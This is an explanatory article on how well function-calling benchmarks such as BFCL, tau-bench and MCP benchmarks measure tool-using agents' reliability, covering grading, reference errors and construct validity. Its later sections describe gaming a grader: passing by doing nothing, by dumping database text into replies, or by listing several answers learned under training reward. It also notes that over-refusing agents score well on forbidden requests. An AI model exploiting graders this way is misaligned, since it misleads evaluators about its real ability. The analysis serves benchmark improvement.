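# How well function-calling benchmarks measure the reliability of tool-using AI agents

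## Function calling and what a benchmark score is used to show

Function calling, also known as tool use, is the ability of a large language model to operate external software in response to a request. On its own, a language model only produces text. Its knowledge stops at its training data, and it cannot look up today's share price or change a record in a database. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how access to search engines, databases and code interpreters makes up for much of what the model lacks. A function call (or tool call) is a structured request from the model to run a named piece of software with stated arguments. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading the results and deciding what to do next.

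A function-calling benchmark is a set of test tasks and a procedure for scoring a model's attempts at them. The most widely cited is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Researchers and companies use the scores to rank models. Agent benchmarks also help to justify deployment decisions, safety certifications and claims of regulatory compliance, according to *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026). Anyone who uses scores in these ways assumes that a good score is evidence of how an agent will behave in deployment.

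### One tool-calling cycle

Suppose a user asks to buy 100 shares of Acme at the market price. The software around the model passes it this request with a list of schemas, which are machine-readable descriptions of each tool's name, purpose, parameters and parameter types. One tool, `get_stock_info`, takes a ticker symbol and returns the current price. Another, `place_order`, takes an order type, a symbol, a price and a number of shares, all of which its schema marks as required.

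The user has not stated a price, so the model cannot yet fill in the order. It writes `get_stock_info(symbol="ACME")`. The surrounding software, not the model, parses this line, runs the function and adds the result, say a price of 227.16, to the model's input. The model then writes `place_order(type="buy", symbol="ACME", price=227.16, amount=100)`. The software submits the order and returns a confirmation, and the model tells the user that the order has been placed.

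The model makes several decisions in this short exchange, and each can go wrong separately. It first has to decide whether to call a tool at all. If the user had asked what a market order is, a plain answer would have been enough, and if the user had left out the number of shares, the model should have asked for it. It then has to pick the tool, perhaps from hundreds with similar names, and supply the arguments, which means turning "Acme" into the correct ticker and the quantity into a number. Finally, it has to respond sensibly to the result. If `place_order` returns an error because the exchange has closed and the agent reports a completed purchase, it has failed badly even though every call it made was correct.

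Many tests score only some of these decisions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of evaluation criteria, gives a typical rule, under which a response is correct if the task needed no call and the model made none, or if the task needed a call and every tool and parameter matched the reference answer. This rule covers the choice to call, the tool and the arguments, but not what the model then tells the user.

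### Correct calls, completed tasks, consistent success

A reader of a benchmark score may want to know whether the model gets single calls right, completes whole tasks, or completes them every time. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) illustrates the difference between a call and a task with two examples. A BFCL-style item might ask for the compound return on an investment over five years and offer a function that calculates compound interest. The model must find the function and pass it the principal, the rate and the period. In tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, a traveller asks to change the destination of a booking. The agent must question the traveller, check the airline's rules on fees and cabin classes, and then make the right changes in a database.

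A model that succeeds on items like the first may still fail tasks like the second. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models at the time did very well on one-off questions but had trouble with memory, long conversations and knowing when not to act. Those models are now old, but the pattern persists. *Agent-Reflex* (2026), which uses the current version of BFCL, notes that a model can score close to the maximum on the hand-written single calls while failing the multi-turn categories.

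Most published scores are averages, which don't show how consistently an agent succeeds. An average of 90% could come from an agent that always completes the same nine tasks out of ten, or from one that fails at random on one attempt in ten, whatever the task. The first agent's owner can learn which jobs not to give it, but the second agent needs supervision on every job. Some benchmarks therefore report pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on a task in all of k independent attempts. According to *Confident and Wrong* (2026), however, most agent benchmarks report the aggregate of a single run. The same paper warns that consistency is not good in itself, since an agent can confidently make the same mistake on every run. An agent that buys the wrong class of Acme shares every time is consistent but not reliable, because reliability for a user means consistent success.

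### From API matching to live tool servers

The benchmarks took up these questions roughly in that order. Those from 2023 mainly tested whether a model could match a request to an API (application programming interface), the set of calls that a piece of software accepts. They include ToolBench, ToolAlpaca, API-Bank and APIBench. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) released APIBench with *Gorilla*, a model they had trained to write API calls. APIBench covered more than 1,600 APIs, many of them for loading machine-learning models from public collections.

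The same Berkeley group launched BFCL on 26 February 2024. Its main grader parses a call into its parts and compares them with a reference answer, a method called AST matching, which avoids running thousands of real functions. The group's announcements, preserved in G-REPA's *bfcl_eval*, a public copy of the project's code, describe three later versions. Version 2, in August 2024, added functions and requests contributed by companies. Version 3, in September, added multi-turn tasks, which it grades by the state of a simulated system. Version 4, released on 17 July 2025, added web search, memory management and a check on sensitivity to format. A BFCL score can therefore refer to quite different tests, depending on the year.

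Tau-bench appeared in 2024 and its successor, tau2-bench, in 2025. Between the two releases, in November 2024, the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Developers previously had to write a separate integration for each tool and each framework, but a tool built to the standard works with any agent that supports it. Several MCP benchmarks followed within a year. *MCP-AgentBench* (2025) has 600 queries over 33 servers and 188 tools, and uses a language model to judge success. *MCP-Universe* (2025) instead runs checks on the outcome, arguing that a language model is a poor judge of tasks whose correct answer changes over time. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) criticizes MCP-Bench for using tasks written to suit the available tools, whereas real users start with a problem and don't know what tools exist.

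### The inference from a score to a dependable agent

A benchmark's grader marks each attempt as passed or failed, and the benchmark combines the marks into a score. Someone then takes the score as a measure of general tool-using skill. When deciding about deployment, someone, often a different person, concludes from this that an agent built on the model will be dependable in a particular job.

Each step rests on its own assumptions. The score can be taken at face value only if the model really completed the tasks it passed and really failed the others. Inferring a general skill requires that the test items represent the wider range of tasks and that the model did not simply learn those items in training. Inferring that an agent is dependable requires the most, because the company's tools, customers and data differ from those in the test, connections drop, and the same request arrives many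 times. The agent may also be badly built even if the model has the skill.

Caban has tried to put the accumulation of errors into a formula. It gives the validity of an agent evaluation an upper limit, the product of three factors: the validity of the tasks, the fidelity of the simulated users and environment, and the soundness of the judging,

$$V_{\text{total}} \leq V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3.$$

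If an evaluation loses 30% of the valid signal in the tasks, 20% in the simulation and 25% in the judging, then 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 leaves 42%. These figures are illustrative, and Caban presents the formula as a heuristic, not a theorem. He could not estimate the judging term for any of the benchmark configurations he examined. The formula also assumes that the losses are independent. If the grader misjudges the same tasks that are badly written, the losses overlap and the formula overstates the total. Still, modest faults at several stages can add up to a large one. The formula covers only the evaluation itself, not how well the score carries over to a real job.

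### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested language models, because traits such as anxiety or intelligence cannot be observed directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test score supports claims about the quality the test is meant to measure. A committee of the American Psychological Association that worked between 1950 and 1954 introduced the term. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic statement of the idea.

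They distinguish construct validity from two simpler ways of validating a test. A tester who cares only about a specific outcome can show that the score predicts it. A tester who can define the full set of relevant tasks can sample from that set systematically. Construct validity is needed when neither the outcome nor the set of tasks is accepted as fully adequate. This applies to tool-using skill because there is no agreed list of everything an agent might have to do and no agreed external measure of dependability.

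Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The scores can be used to predict sweating without interpreting what the test measures. But if someone claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, rival explanations such as academic ambition become relevant. A correlation of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale supports the claim, and negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims count against the ambition explanation. A function-calling score also has rival explanations to rule out, including familiarity with the output format and memory of the test items.

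The first kind of evidence to look for in a function-calling benchmark is coverage of the skill. Caban asks whether tests of "agentic tool use" sample the full range of behaviour or just the part that a program can easily score. For example, Hu and colleagues note that many earlier benchmarks assumed a tool call was needed, so they could not detect a model that calls tools needlessly.

The grading also has to be correct. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 attempts at tasks from BFCL, tau2-bench and two MCP benchmarks, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 cases (18.5%). The audit used only one model for each benchmark, and the paper introduces a competing benchmark, so the exact rate may not hold elsewhere. But even half that error rate would exceed the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

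The relations among a benchmark's sub-scores are also evidence of what it measures. Two categories meant to test the same ability should rank models in much the same way, and neither should correlate too closely with scores for an unrelated ability. Cronbach and Meehl noted, however, that high agreement supports a test only if the theory of the trait predicts it. If BFCL's single calls and multi-turn tasks draw on different skills, as the uneven results suggest, the two categories should rank models somewhat differently, and an average over both hides that difference.

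Checking whether agents with higher scores fail less often in real use gives the most direct evidence about dependability. But the outside measure may be no better than the test. A company's count of customer complaints, for instance, will miss every error that the customer did not notice. Cronbach and Meehl also discuss coaching, which leaves a test valid if it improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, but makes the test a poor measure if only the score rises. The same reasoning applies to a model trained on tasks resembling the benchmark.

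Cronbach and Meehl argued that researchers should state a test's degree of validity as definitely as possible, rather than declare the test valid. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists follow this advice and that the validity of many popular measures remains unknown.

### How language-model benchmarks measure up

The record in AI is similar. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The review began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out clearly unsuitable papers, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final set by hand. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was said to measure, what tasks and scoring it used, and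 how its authors defended their claims.

About 78% of the articles defined the phenomenon they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching against a reference answer was the most common scoring method, used at least in part by 81%. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so most readers could not tell a real difference from noise. Just over half (53%) offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

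Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark designers:

- define the phenomenon, and measure its components separately;
- measure that phenomenon and nothing else;
- build a representative set of tasks;
- acknowledge the limits of reused data;
- prepare for contamination, meaning a model's prior exposure to test items or answers;
- use statistical methods to compare models;
- analyse the errors that models make;
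- justify the benchmark's construct validity.

The percentages are approximate because one reviewer did the main coding of most papers, and agreement on the 46 papers that two people reviewed was only moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. BFCL's paper came out in 2025, after the period covered, so the counts describe the field around BFCL rather than BFCL itself.

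One recommendation from Bean and colleagues is to test strict output formats separately, so that a formatting error is not mistaken for a lack of ability. This is awkward to apply to function calling, where writing a well-formed call is part of the ability because software will reject a malformed one. Yet writing the number of shares as text when the schema asks for an integer is a much smaller mistake than ordering shares in the wrong company, and a grader that matches calls against a reference answer may fail both.

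## Single calls compared with a reference answer

In the single-turn part of BFCL, the model receives a request and one or more schemas, writes its call, and the item ends. In most items the call is never run, so the model doesn't have to interpret a result or recover from an error. The score depends entirely on how the call compares with a reference answer.

### Four kinds of call

EvalScope, a software package that runs the benchmark, lists the size of every category in its documentation, *BFCL-v4*. Version 4 has 1,150 hand-written call items and 1,351 "live" items contributed by users, with the same four categories in both sets.

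A simple item offers one function and needs one call. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a port of the benchmark to another testing framework, reproduces an example. A player says that a die has a 60% chance of landing on six and asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The only tool is `calc_binomial_probability`, and the reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. The model has to work out which number is which and turn a percentage into a fraction. (This item comes from an older category in which the harness ran the call, but the request and schema have the same form as in the items that BFCL now grades by matching.)

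A "multiple" item offers several functions, and the model should call one of them. A "parallel" item requires several independent calls to the same function. In one example, a user wants the sales tax on three purchases, in Chicago, Sacramento and Portland. A "parallel-multiple" item offers several functions to choose from and requires several calls.

| Category | Hand-written items | Live items |
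|---|---|---|
| Simple | 550 (400 Python, 100 Java, 50 JavaScript) | 258 |
| Multiple | 200 | 1,053 |
| Parallel | 200 | 16 |
| Parallel-multiple | 200 | 24 |
| Total | 1,150 | 1,351 |

Items in the "multiple" category make up 78% of the live set, and only 40 items need more than one call. Only 16 of the live items are in the parallel category, so each is worth 6.25 percentage points of that category's score. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) lists live parallel scores of 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 81.25% for Qwen3-32B, a difference of one item (14 correct against 13).

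Most requests are also short. The hand-written items in the simple Python and multiple categories average about 120 characters, roughly one sentence. The live items are a little longer on average, and a few run to thousands of characters. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues compared BFCL's hand-written Python items with a data set they had generated to be varied. They found BFCL's language less diverse on most of their measures, though they had an interest in that result. Still, handling a customer who rambles, or who mentions the account number three sentences before the question, is a different test from handling a one-line request that contains every value in order.

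### AST matching step by step

An abstract syntax tree (AST) is the structure that a programming language's parser builds from code. For a function call, it separates the function's name from the names and values of its arguments. When a benchmark compares trees instead of raw text, spacing and the order of named arguments don't affect the result.

The closest examination of BFCL's checker comes from *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026), which describes a router, a small program that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to write the right tool call. To train the router, the team had to grade a very large number of calls, and they collected cases in which BFCL's checker gave the wrong verdict. In one of these cases, the tool is `search_books` and the reference call is `search_books(keywords=["mystery", "haunted house"], genre="mystery")`.

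If a model writes exactly this, the harness first parses the output into its parts. In native function-calling mode, the software serving the model returns the call in a dedicated field. In prompt mode, the tool descriptions are given as plain text and the harness has to find the call in the reply. Either the serving software or the harness must therefore be able to parse the model's format. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) had to pair each open model with a suitable parser before running BFCL. It found no description of the format for one family of models reportedly trained for tool calling.

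After parsing, the checker confirms that the function's name exactly matches the reference. It then checks that the call includes every required argument and none that the schema lacks. Next, it checks the argument types. The schema requires a list of keywords and a string for the genre, and the call supplies both. Last, the checker looks up each value in a list of values that the benchmark's authors accept for that argument. The list allows for harmless variation, such as "Illinois" or "IL" for a state. The call to `search_books` passes every check.

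GPT-5.3-chat, an OpenAI model, wrote `search_books(keywords=["haunted house", "mystery"], genre="mystery")`. The function name, arguments, types and both keywords are correct. But the checker compares lists element by element, and the reference answer has "mystery" first, so the call fails. The search would presumably return the same books whichever keyword came first.

When an item requires several calls, they may come in any order, since none depends on another's result, but all must match. A model that gets the sales tax right for Chicago and Sacramento but wrong for Portland scores nothing on the item. *PluginEval* (2026), a later benchmark, uses the same rule to keep half-finished requests from inflating the score. The rule suits a user who needs all three figures, but it doesn't distinguish a model that nearly succeeded from one that produced nonsense.

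Researchers who reimplement these rules in their own software sometimes change them. *UniACE* (2026) turns them into instructions for a language-model judge. As in BFCL, the judge must be strict about function names and ignore the order of parallel calls, but it may also accept some conversions between text and integers. A call that orders "100" shares, with the number written as text, could therefore pass this judge but fail a strict type check. As a result, two papers can both report a BFCL score while using slightly different definitions of a correct call.

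### What matching gains and what it leaves out

Matching a call against a reference answer doesn't require running the function, so a benchmark can include a bank's transfer function without connecting to a bank. Adding a function only requires writing a schema and a reference answer. Agarwal's team chose matching because their requests involved thousands of different tools, many of them private services they could not run.

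The verdicts are also cheap and repeatable. *Notation Matters* (2026), which used four benchmarks to compare ways of writing schemas, calls BFCL the most reproducible of them because it grades with a fixed rule instead of a language-model judge. This applies only to the grading, since a model may still write a different call on the next run. Agarwal and colleagues tried using a strong language model to judge single calls but dropped it because it was expensive, its verdicts varied, and it often approved calls with a subtly wrong value. Measures of textual similarity did no better, since a wrong call can look almost identical to the right one.

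That last problem is serious for tools that act on the world. In one of BFCL's share-trading tasks, a user wants to buy 150 shares. Changing "Buy" to "Sell" reverses the transaction, and adding a zero to the amount makes it ten times larger, yet either call shares nearly all its text with the correct one. An exact comparison catches both errors but gives them the same mark as the reordered keywords. *PluginEval* partly addresses this by sorting failures into categories, including missing arguments, wrong values, and date and time errors, which shows developers what kinds of mistakes a model tends to make.

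A more basic limit is that the checker compares the call with a reference call, not with what the user needed done. Vaghasiya and colleagues make this criticism of call matching in general. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a study of how small models learn the effects of their tools, makes more specific criticisms of BFCL. The benchmark's score does not reflect whether the model should have asked for confirmation before acting, whether the call overwrites something the model has not read, or whether it repeats an earlier call, so a model with a perfect score on single calls can still place the same order twice.

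It is harder to say how often the single-turn verdicts are wrong in practice. An expert review by Vaghasiya's team found that 40 of 200 BFCL verdicts were wrong, but the paper gives a breakdown only for a batch of 50 multi-turn tasks. Those tasks have a different grader and different faults, so we can infer little about AST matching from the 20% figure.

### Two checkers, one set of outputs

Agarwal and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. They graded the same GPT-5.3-chat answers twice, once with BFCL's checker and once with their own, so any difference in score comes from the grading. The test items came from BFCL, three large collections from AI developers (Glaive, Salesforce's xLAM-60K and Nous Research's Hermes) and ConFETTI, a smaller set of conversations written by people.

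| Data set | Items | Score with BFCL's checker | Score with Agarwal and colleagues' checker | Only BFCL's checker fails the call | Only BFCL's checker passes the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn | 2,351 | 84.13% | 86.73% | 67 | 6 |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.73% | 86.49% | 2,531 | 139 |
| Glaive | 83,814 | 43.99% | 88.46% | 37,277 | 2 |
| xLAM-60K | 60,000 | 17.35% | 82.32% | 39,302 | 323 |
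| ConFETTI | 506 | 0.00% | 53.16% | 269 | 0 |

The BFCL row leaves out the 150 Java and JavaScript items. On the other data sets the differences are very large, and a score of zero on ConFETTI is implausible for a model that gets most calls right elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues trace the false failures to five kinds of bias in the checker.

Three of them concern calls that differ from the reference but mean the same thing. The first is the order of items in a list, as with the book search. The second is default values. For a tool that lists top players, the reference call gives `limit=50` and `page=0`, and the model wrote only `limit=50`. The two calls do the same thing because the schema sets the default page to 0, but the checker requires every argument in the reference and ignores the default. The third is the spelling of text values. The checker rejects "15 June" when the reference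 has "15th June", and it rejects a timestamp that lacks the final Z marking universal time.

The other two biases make the checker reject calls that match the reference exactly. In the first, many schemas label a structured argument with the standard type name "object", but BFCL's checker has no entry for that name, so it crashes and marks the item wrong. The BFCL items that EvalScope and Inspect Evals reproduce use the label "dict" instead, which would explain why the fault has little effect on BFCL itself. The second arises because BFCL stores the accepted values for an argument as a list. If the correct value is itself a list of lists, the checker treats the inner lists as alternatives and accepts only one of them. It therefore rejects the correct call to a tool that finds the common elements of three lists, because that call has to supply all three.

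Patil and colleagues built the BFCL checker for their own items, whose schemas and reference answers follow their own conventions. On those items, the two checkers disagree in 73 of 2,351 cases and the scores differ by 2.6 points, so the xLAM and ConFETTI rows are not a fair basis for judging the BFCL leaderboard. The risk is much greater for people who use the checker on other data. A company that writes tests for its own tools and grades them with BFCL's code could conclude that a good model is useless. *CONFETTI* (2025) avoids this problem by using a softer version of AST matching, in which another model scores how well text values agree with the reference.

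The newer checker is also imperfect. When two multi-word strings differ, it converts them into numerical representations of their meaning and accepts the pair if the similarity is at least 0.85. This rule correctly accepts "15 June", but it might also accept a neighbouring date. Agarwal and colleagues validated their checker with software tests, manual review of random entries and a language-model judge, but they report no rate of agreement with human experts. The comparison also covers only one model.

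Even 2.6 points can matter when models are close. In the August 2025 scores from *Reasoning through Exploration*, at least six models lie between 87.33% and 88.15% on the hand-written calls. Their ranking doesn't change if the checker wrongly fails all models equally often, but it partly reflects style if one model habitually writes "15 June" and another "15th June". Comparing both checkers across many models on BFCL's items would show which is the case, but Agarwal's table does not include that comparison.

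### Errors in the reference answers

Even a perfect checker would misjudge some calls if the reference answers were wrong. While working with ConFETTI, Agarwal and colleagues noticed labels that did not fit the conversations and reviewed all 506 entries. GPT-5 read each conversation with its tools and reference call and flagged suspected errors. A human reviewer then accepted the proposed correction, declined it or edited the entry by hand. After two rounds, they had changed 138 entries, or 27%.

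The reference call was corrected in 71 entries. Before the corrections, a model that answered these requests correctly would have failed. In one entry, the user asks about a savings account, but the reference gives the checking account number. In another, the user wants an appointment at 4:20 p.m. Eastern time, but the reference books it for 09:20 UTC instead of 20:20. In 14 entries, the reference used the wrong function.

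The reviewers also reworded the conversation in 86 entries, 19 of which had a faulty reference call as well. In nearly all of these entries, the user gave a date without a year, but the reference call contained a specific year, such as 2023. A model would fail if it assumed the current year or sensibly asked which year the user meant. Changing the reference would not have helped, because the request had no single correct answer without a year.

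The true number of errors may be higher, since the human reviewer saw only what GPT-5 had flagged, or lower, if the reviewer accepted the model's suggestions too readily. The 27% figure is for ConFETTI, where each call depends on a long conversation, and does not carry over to BFCL's one-sentence requests. But a missing year or a swapped account number is easy to overlook in any data set, and matching cannot detect such errors because the checker treats the reference answer as correct.

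### Tests of restraint

BFCL also includes items in which the right response is to make no call, a test known as irrelevance detection. The 240 hand-written and 884 live items of this kind make up almost a third of the single-turn part. Another 16 live items test whether the model makes a call when a suitable tool is available.

One hand-written item asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres. The only available tool is `determine_body_mass_index`, which takes a person's weight in kilograms and height in metres. A model might wrongly call it with the height of 5 metres and a made-up weight. The reference answer is empty, meaning that the model should not call the tool. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) explains that a model may either say that the tool does not fit or answer the question in text, and *LoopTool* (2025) gives the score as the number of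 correct non-calls divided by the number of items. Since only the absence of a call counts, a model that gives the area as 50 square metres would score the same as one that gives the correct 25.

A fairly small model can learn to pass such items. Greenstein and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on a different set of synthetic examples, and tested them on the 240 hand-written items. The three versions scored 92.9%, 95.4% and 97.5%, with 17, 11 and 6 errors. The best and worst differed by eleven items, and the version with the most errors here was the best of the three on BFCL's hand-written Python items as a whole.

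The same three versions did far worse on no-call items from the other data sets in the study, scoring between 28.5% and 69.4%. The comparison is inexact because a language model judged those answers and some of the items were of a different kind. In the set that Greenstein's team generated, some requests lack necessary information, such as the destination of a flight from Paris. The team also chose unsuitable tools that resembled the request, whereas it is easy to rule out a body-mass calculator for a geometry problem. Still, a model that calls tools needlessly in a third or more of such cases has not learned in general when to avoid calling a tool, even if it errs on only 6 of BFCL's 240 items.

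The scores are also very sensitive to the test set-up. In Greenstein's study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without the extra training got only three of the 240 items right (1.3%). *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 79.0% on irrelevance items for what appears to be the same model. The most likely explanation is a difference in the prompt or in how the harness reads the output, so irrelevance scores from different papers should not be put in the same table.

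*Inference for Reasoning Models* also shows how an irrelevance score can mislead. One of its models wrote tool calls in a format that the parser could not read. The scorer treated these outputs as containing no call, so the model scored 97.5% for abstaining but only 10.5% on items that required a call. The paper identifies the fault and excludes the model from its comparison. In any harness with this weakness, a model that writes unreadable calls appears to abstain correctly, so an irrelevance score means little without the model's accuracy on items that require a call.

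Where the parser works, however, a buyer can learn something from a model's restraint that call accuracy does not show. In the same paper, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B scored almost the same on AST matching, at 54.5% and 55.5%. Yet Mistral-7B held back on only 46% of the irrelevance items, where no call was appropriate, against 79% for Llama-3.1-8B. These are small models, but *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, from April 2026, found that even the leading models of the time averaged only 80.2% on this test.

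*Small agents should know what their tools do* found one pattern in the irrelevance items its trained models got wrong: the tool matched the topic of the request but not what the user wanted done. Training the model to decline when a needed tool was missing did not help, because BFCL items always include some function with a plausible name. After this training, the score on live items fell from 74.4% to 66.4%. Training on near misses, in which a tool is close to the request but wrong for it, raised irrelevance detection from 75.0% to 89.6%. However, it also made the model worse at asking for confirmation before using unfamiliar tools, which BFCL's single-turn score does not measure.

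Near misses are also the more likely problem in practice. For example, the share-trading agent might have a tool for placing orders but none for cancelling them when a customer asks it to cancel this morning's purchase of Acme. Selling 100 shares would look like a solution, but it would be a new transaction that the customer never requested. The agent should say that it cannot cancel the order. A working agent will usually have some tools that suit the conversation and others that do not, so *PluginEval* separates items where the model must avoid one particular tool from items where it must call no tool. BFCL's irrelevance items are all of the second kind.

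Single-turn items also leave out the decisions that arise when the right tool is available. An agent may need to wait for the customer's approval, or check whether an earlier order went through before sending it again. Those decisions depend on earlier events, which single-turn items don't include.

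## Multi-turn tasks scored by the state of a simulated system

In a multi-turn task, the agent receives several messages from a user and calls tools that read or change the records of a simulated system, such as a share-trading account or an airline's reservations. State-based scoring compares the final state of the system with the state it should be in. For example, if the agent sends the same order twice, a grader can catch the mistake because the account contains two orders.

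### BFCL's scripted conversations

BFCL has 800 multi-turn tasks. Their tools belong to small simulated services, including a file system, a share-trading platform and a travel booking service, which run as ordinary programs inside the harness. The user's messages are written in advance, so the harness sends the next one regardless of the model's reply.

The tasks come in four variants. Suppose a customer asks for the price of Acme stock in one message and orders 100 shares in the next. In the base variant, the model has all the information and tools it needs. In the missing-parameter variant, the customer leaves out the number of shares and gives it only in a later message, so the model should ask for it instead of guessing. In the missing-function variant, `place_order` is unavailable until later in the conversation, and the model should recognise that it cannot place the order before then.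 In the long-context variant, the services contain large amounts of irrelevant data, and the model has to find the price in it.

Models with similar total scores can differ on individual variants. *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training small models for these tasks, also reports scores for several commercial models from late 2025. The percentages suggest a set of 80 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 57.5% and Gemini 3 Pro passed 53.75%, but on the missing-parameter tasks Sonnet passed 59% and Gemini 36%. That variant has about 22 tasks, so the gap is five tasks and is only weak evidence that Gemini had more trouble when a value was missing.

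The reward that Zhong and colleagues use in training shows how state-based scoring works on BFCL. It multiplies two values, each either 0 or 1:

$$R = R_{\text{state}} \times R_{\text{action}}.$$

The software sets the first value by running the reference calls on the service and comparing the resulting files or records with those the model's run produced, which must match exactly. The second value is 1 only if the model's run includes every essential call in the reference answer with the correct parameters. This condition is needed because some calls don't change the service's state. For example, looking up a share price leaves the account unchanged, so the account's state can't show whether the model did it.

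Comparing states gives the model freedom that AST matching does not, such as listing a folder before opening a file, or making a wrong call and undoing it. The list of essential calls removes some of this freedom. A model that moves a file by copying it and deleting the original reaches the right state, but fails if the reference treats the move command as essential.

### Policies, databases and simulated customers

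In tau-bench's customer-service tasks, a second language model plays the customer in place of a script. Its instruction says who the customer is and what they want. The agent never sees that instruction, so it has to learn the customer's request by asking. It also has to refuse requests that the company's written policy forbids.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) explains that to pass, the final database must be identical to the single expected outcome, and the agent's messages must contain any information the task requires. The grader checks the messages by searching for literal text. If the customer asks for the size of a refund and the reference answer is "327.50", that string has to appear in the agent's messages.

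*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the retail and airline domains and adds a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools.

| Domain | Tasks | Company database | Agent's tools | Customer's tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 115 | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 13 | None |
| Airline | 50 | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations | 12 | None |
| Telecom | 114 | 5 plans, 9 lines, 4 customers | 13 | 30 |

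In a telecom task, a customer might complain that mobile data has stopped working. The cause could be that the company's records show no roaming service for the line, or that the phone is in airplane mode. The agent can change the records but not the phone, so it has to ask the customer to check the status bar and turn off airplane mode. The customer model then calls a tool that changes the state of a simulated phone and reports the result to the agent.

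A program builds the telecom tasks by combining small faults, with at most one from each of 15 groups. Each fault comes with functions that create it, repair it and test whether the repair worked. The program then confirms that the full set of repairs solves the task and that the task stays unsolved until the last repair. It produced 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues selected a balanced set of 114. The grader only runs the tests on the final state, for example checking whether the phone has a connection, so an agent may make the repairs in any order that works.

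An agent can also attempt the telecom tasks without a customer, operating the phone's tools itself. Comparing the two setups separates the difficulty of the diagnosis from the difficulty of the conversation. Success rates were 18 points lower for GPT-4.1 and 25 points lower for o4-mini when the agent had to guide a customer than when it controlled everything. Both models date from April 2025, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current agents. But real support agents have to guide customers through the steps, and BFCL's fixed scripts cannot test this ability.

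### An agent that does nothing

Some tau-bench tasks involve a request that the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing can pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent based on GPT-4o.

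A failure on these tasks is still informative. GPT-4o must have failed some of the tasks that the empty agent passed, since otherwise it would have scored at least 38%. It presumably made changes that the policy forbids, which is the error the tasks are designed to catch. A pass is harder to interpret, because an agent that looks up the ticket, applies the rule and explains the refusal gets the same mark as one that misunderstands the request and gives up. BFCL's irrelevance items have a similar weakness. An agent that refuses too readily will do well on forbidden requests and badly on the rest, so a buyer would learn more from a separate score for forbidden requests than from the combined one.

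The text search is flawed in a different way, since it ignores everything in the message except the expected answer. Zhu and colleagues found that 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks use text from the database as the reference answer. An agent could pass these tasks by copying the whole database into its reply. A model rewarded during training for passing them could learn a milder version of this, listing several possible answers instead of only the right one.

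### The audit of 496 runs

The do-nothing agent's results show that wrong passes are possible, but not how often a working agent receives a wrong verdict. The audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, which found disagreements in 92 of 496 runs, comes closer to measuring that rate. Three experts independently judged each run from the request, the calls and their results, the state changes and the final reply, then settled their differences. The work took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes a run.

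The experts rejected 11 of 112 verdicts on tau2-bench (9.8%), about half the 20.0% rate on BFCL v4. The remaining 41 disagreements came from two MCP benchmarks that use a language model as the grader. The audit used one model per benchmark, with MiniMax-M2.7 on BFCL v4 and Kimi-K2.6 on tau2-bench, so it cannot show whether the errors change the ranking of models.

The paper describes 50 base-variant BFCL tasks. The grader failed 25, 20 because the final state did not match the reference and five because the model's response in some turn was empty. Some of the mismatches were real failures, in which the agent left out a required action. In others, the only difference was a punctuation mark or a field irrelevant to the request. Sometimes the run ended before a later step that would have corrected the state. The paper doesn't report how many mismatches were of each kind, so the error rate for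 BFCL's multi-turn tasks remains unknown.

Such errors occur because the states must match exactly. If the agent is asked to post a message and adds a full stop, the stored text differs from the reference and the run fails, even though the user would not care. As with single calls, a looser comparison could let real errors through unless someone specifies which fields must match exactly.

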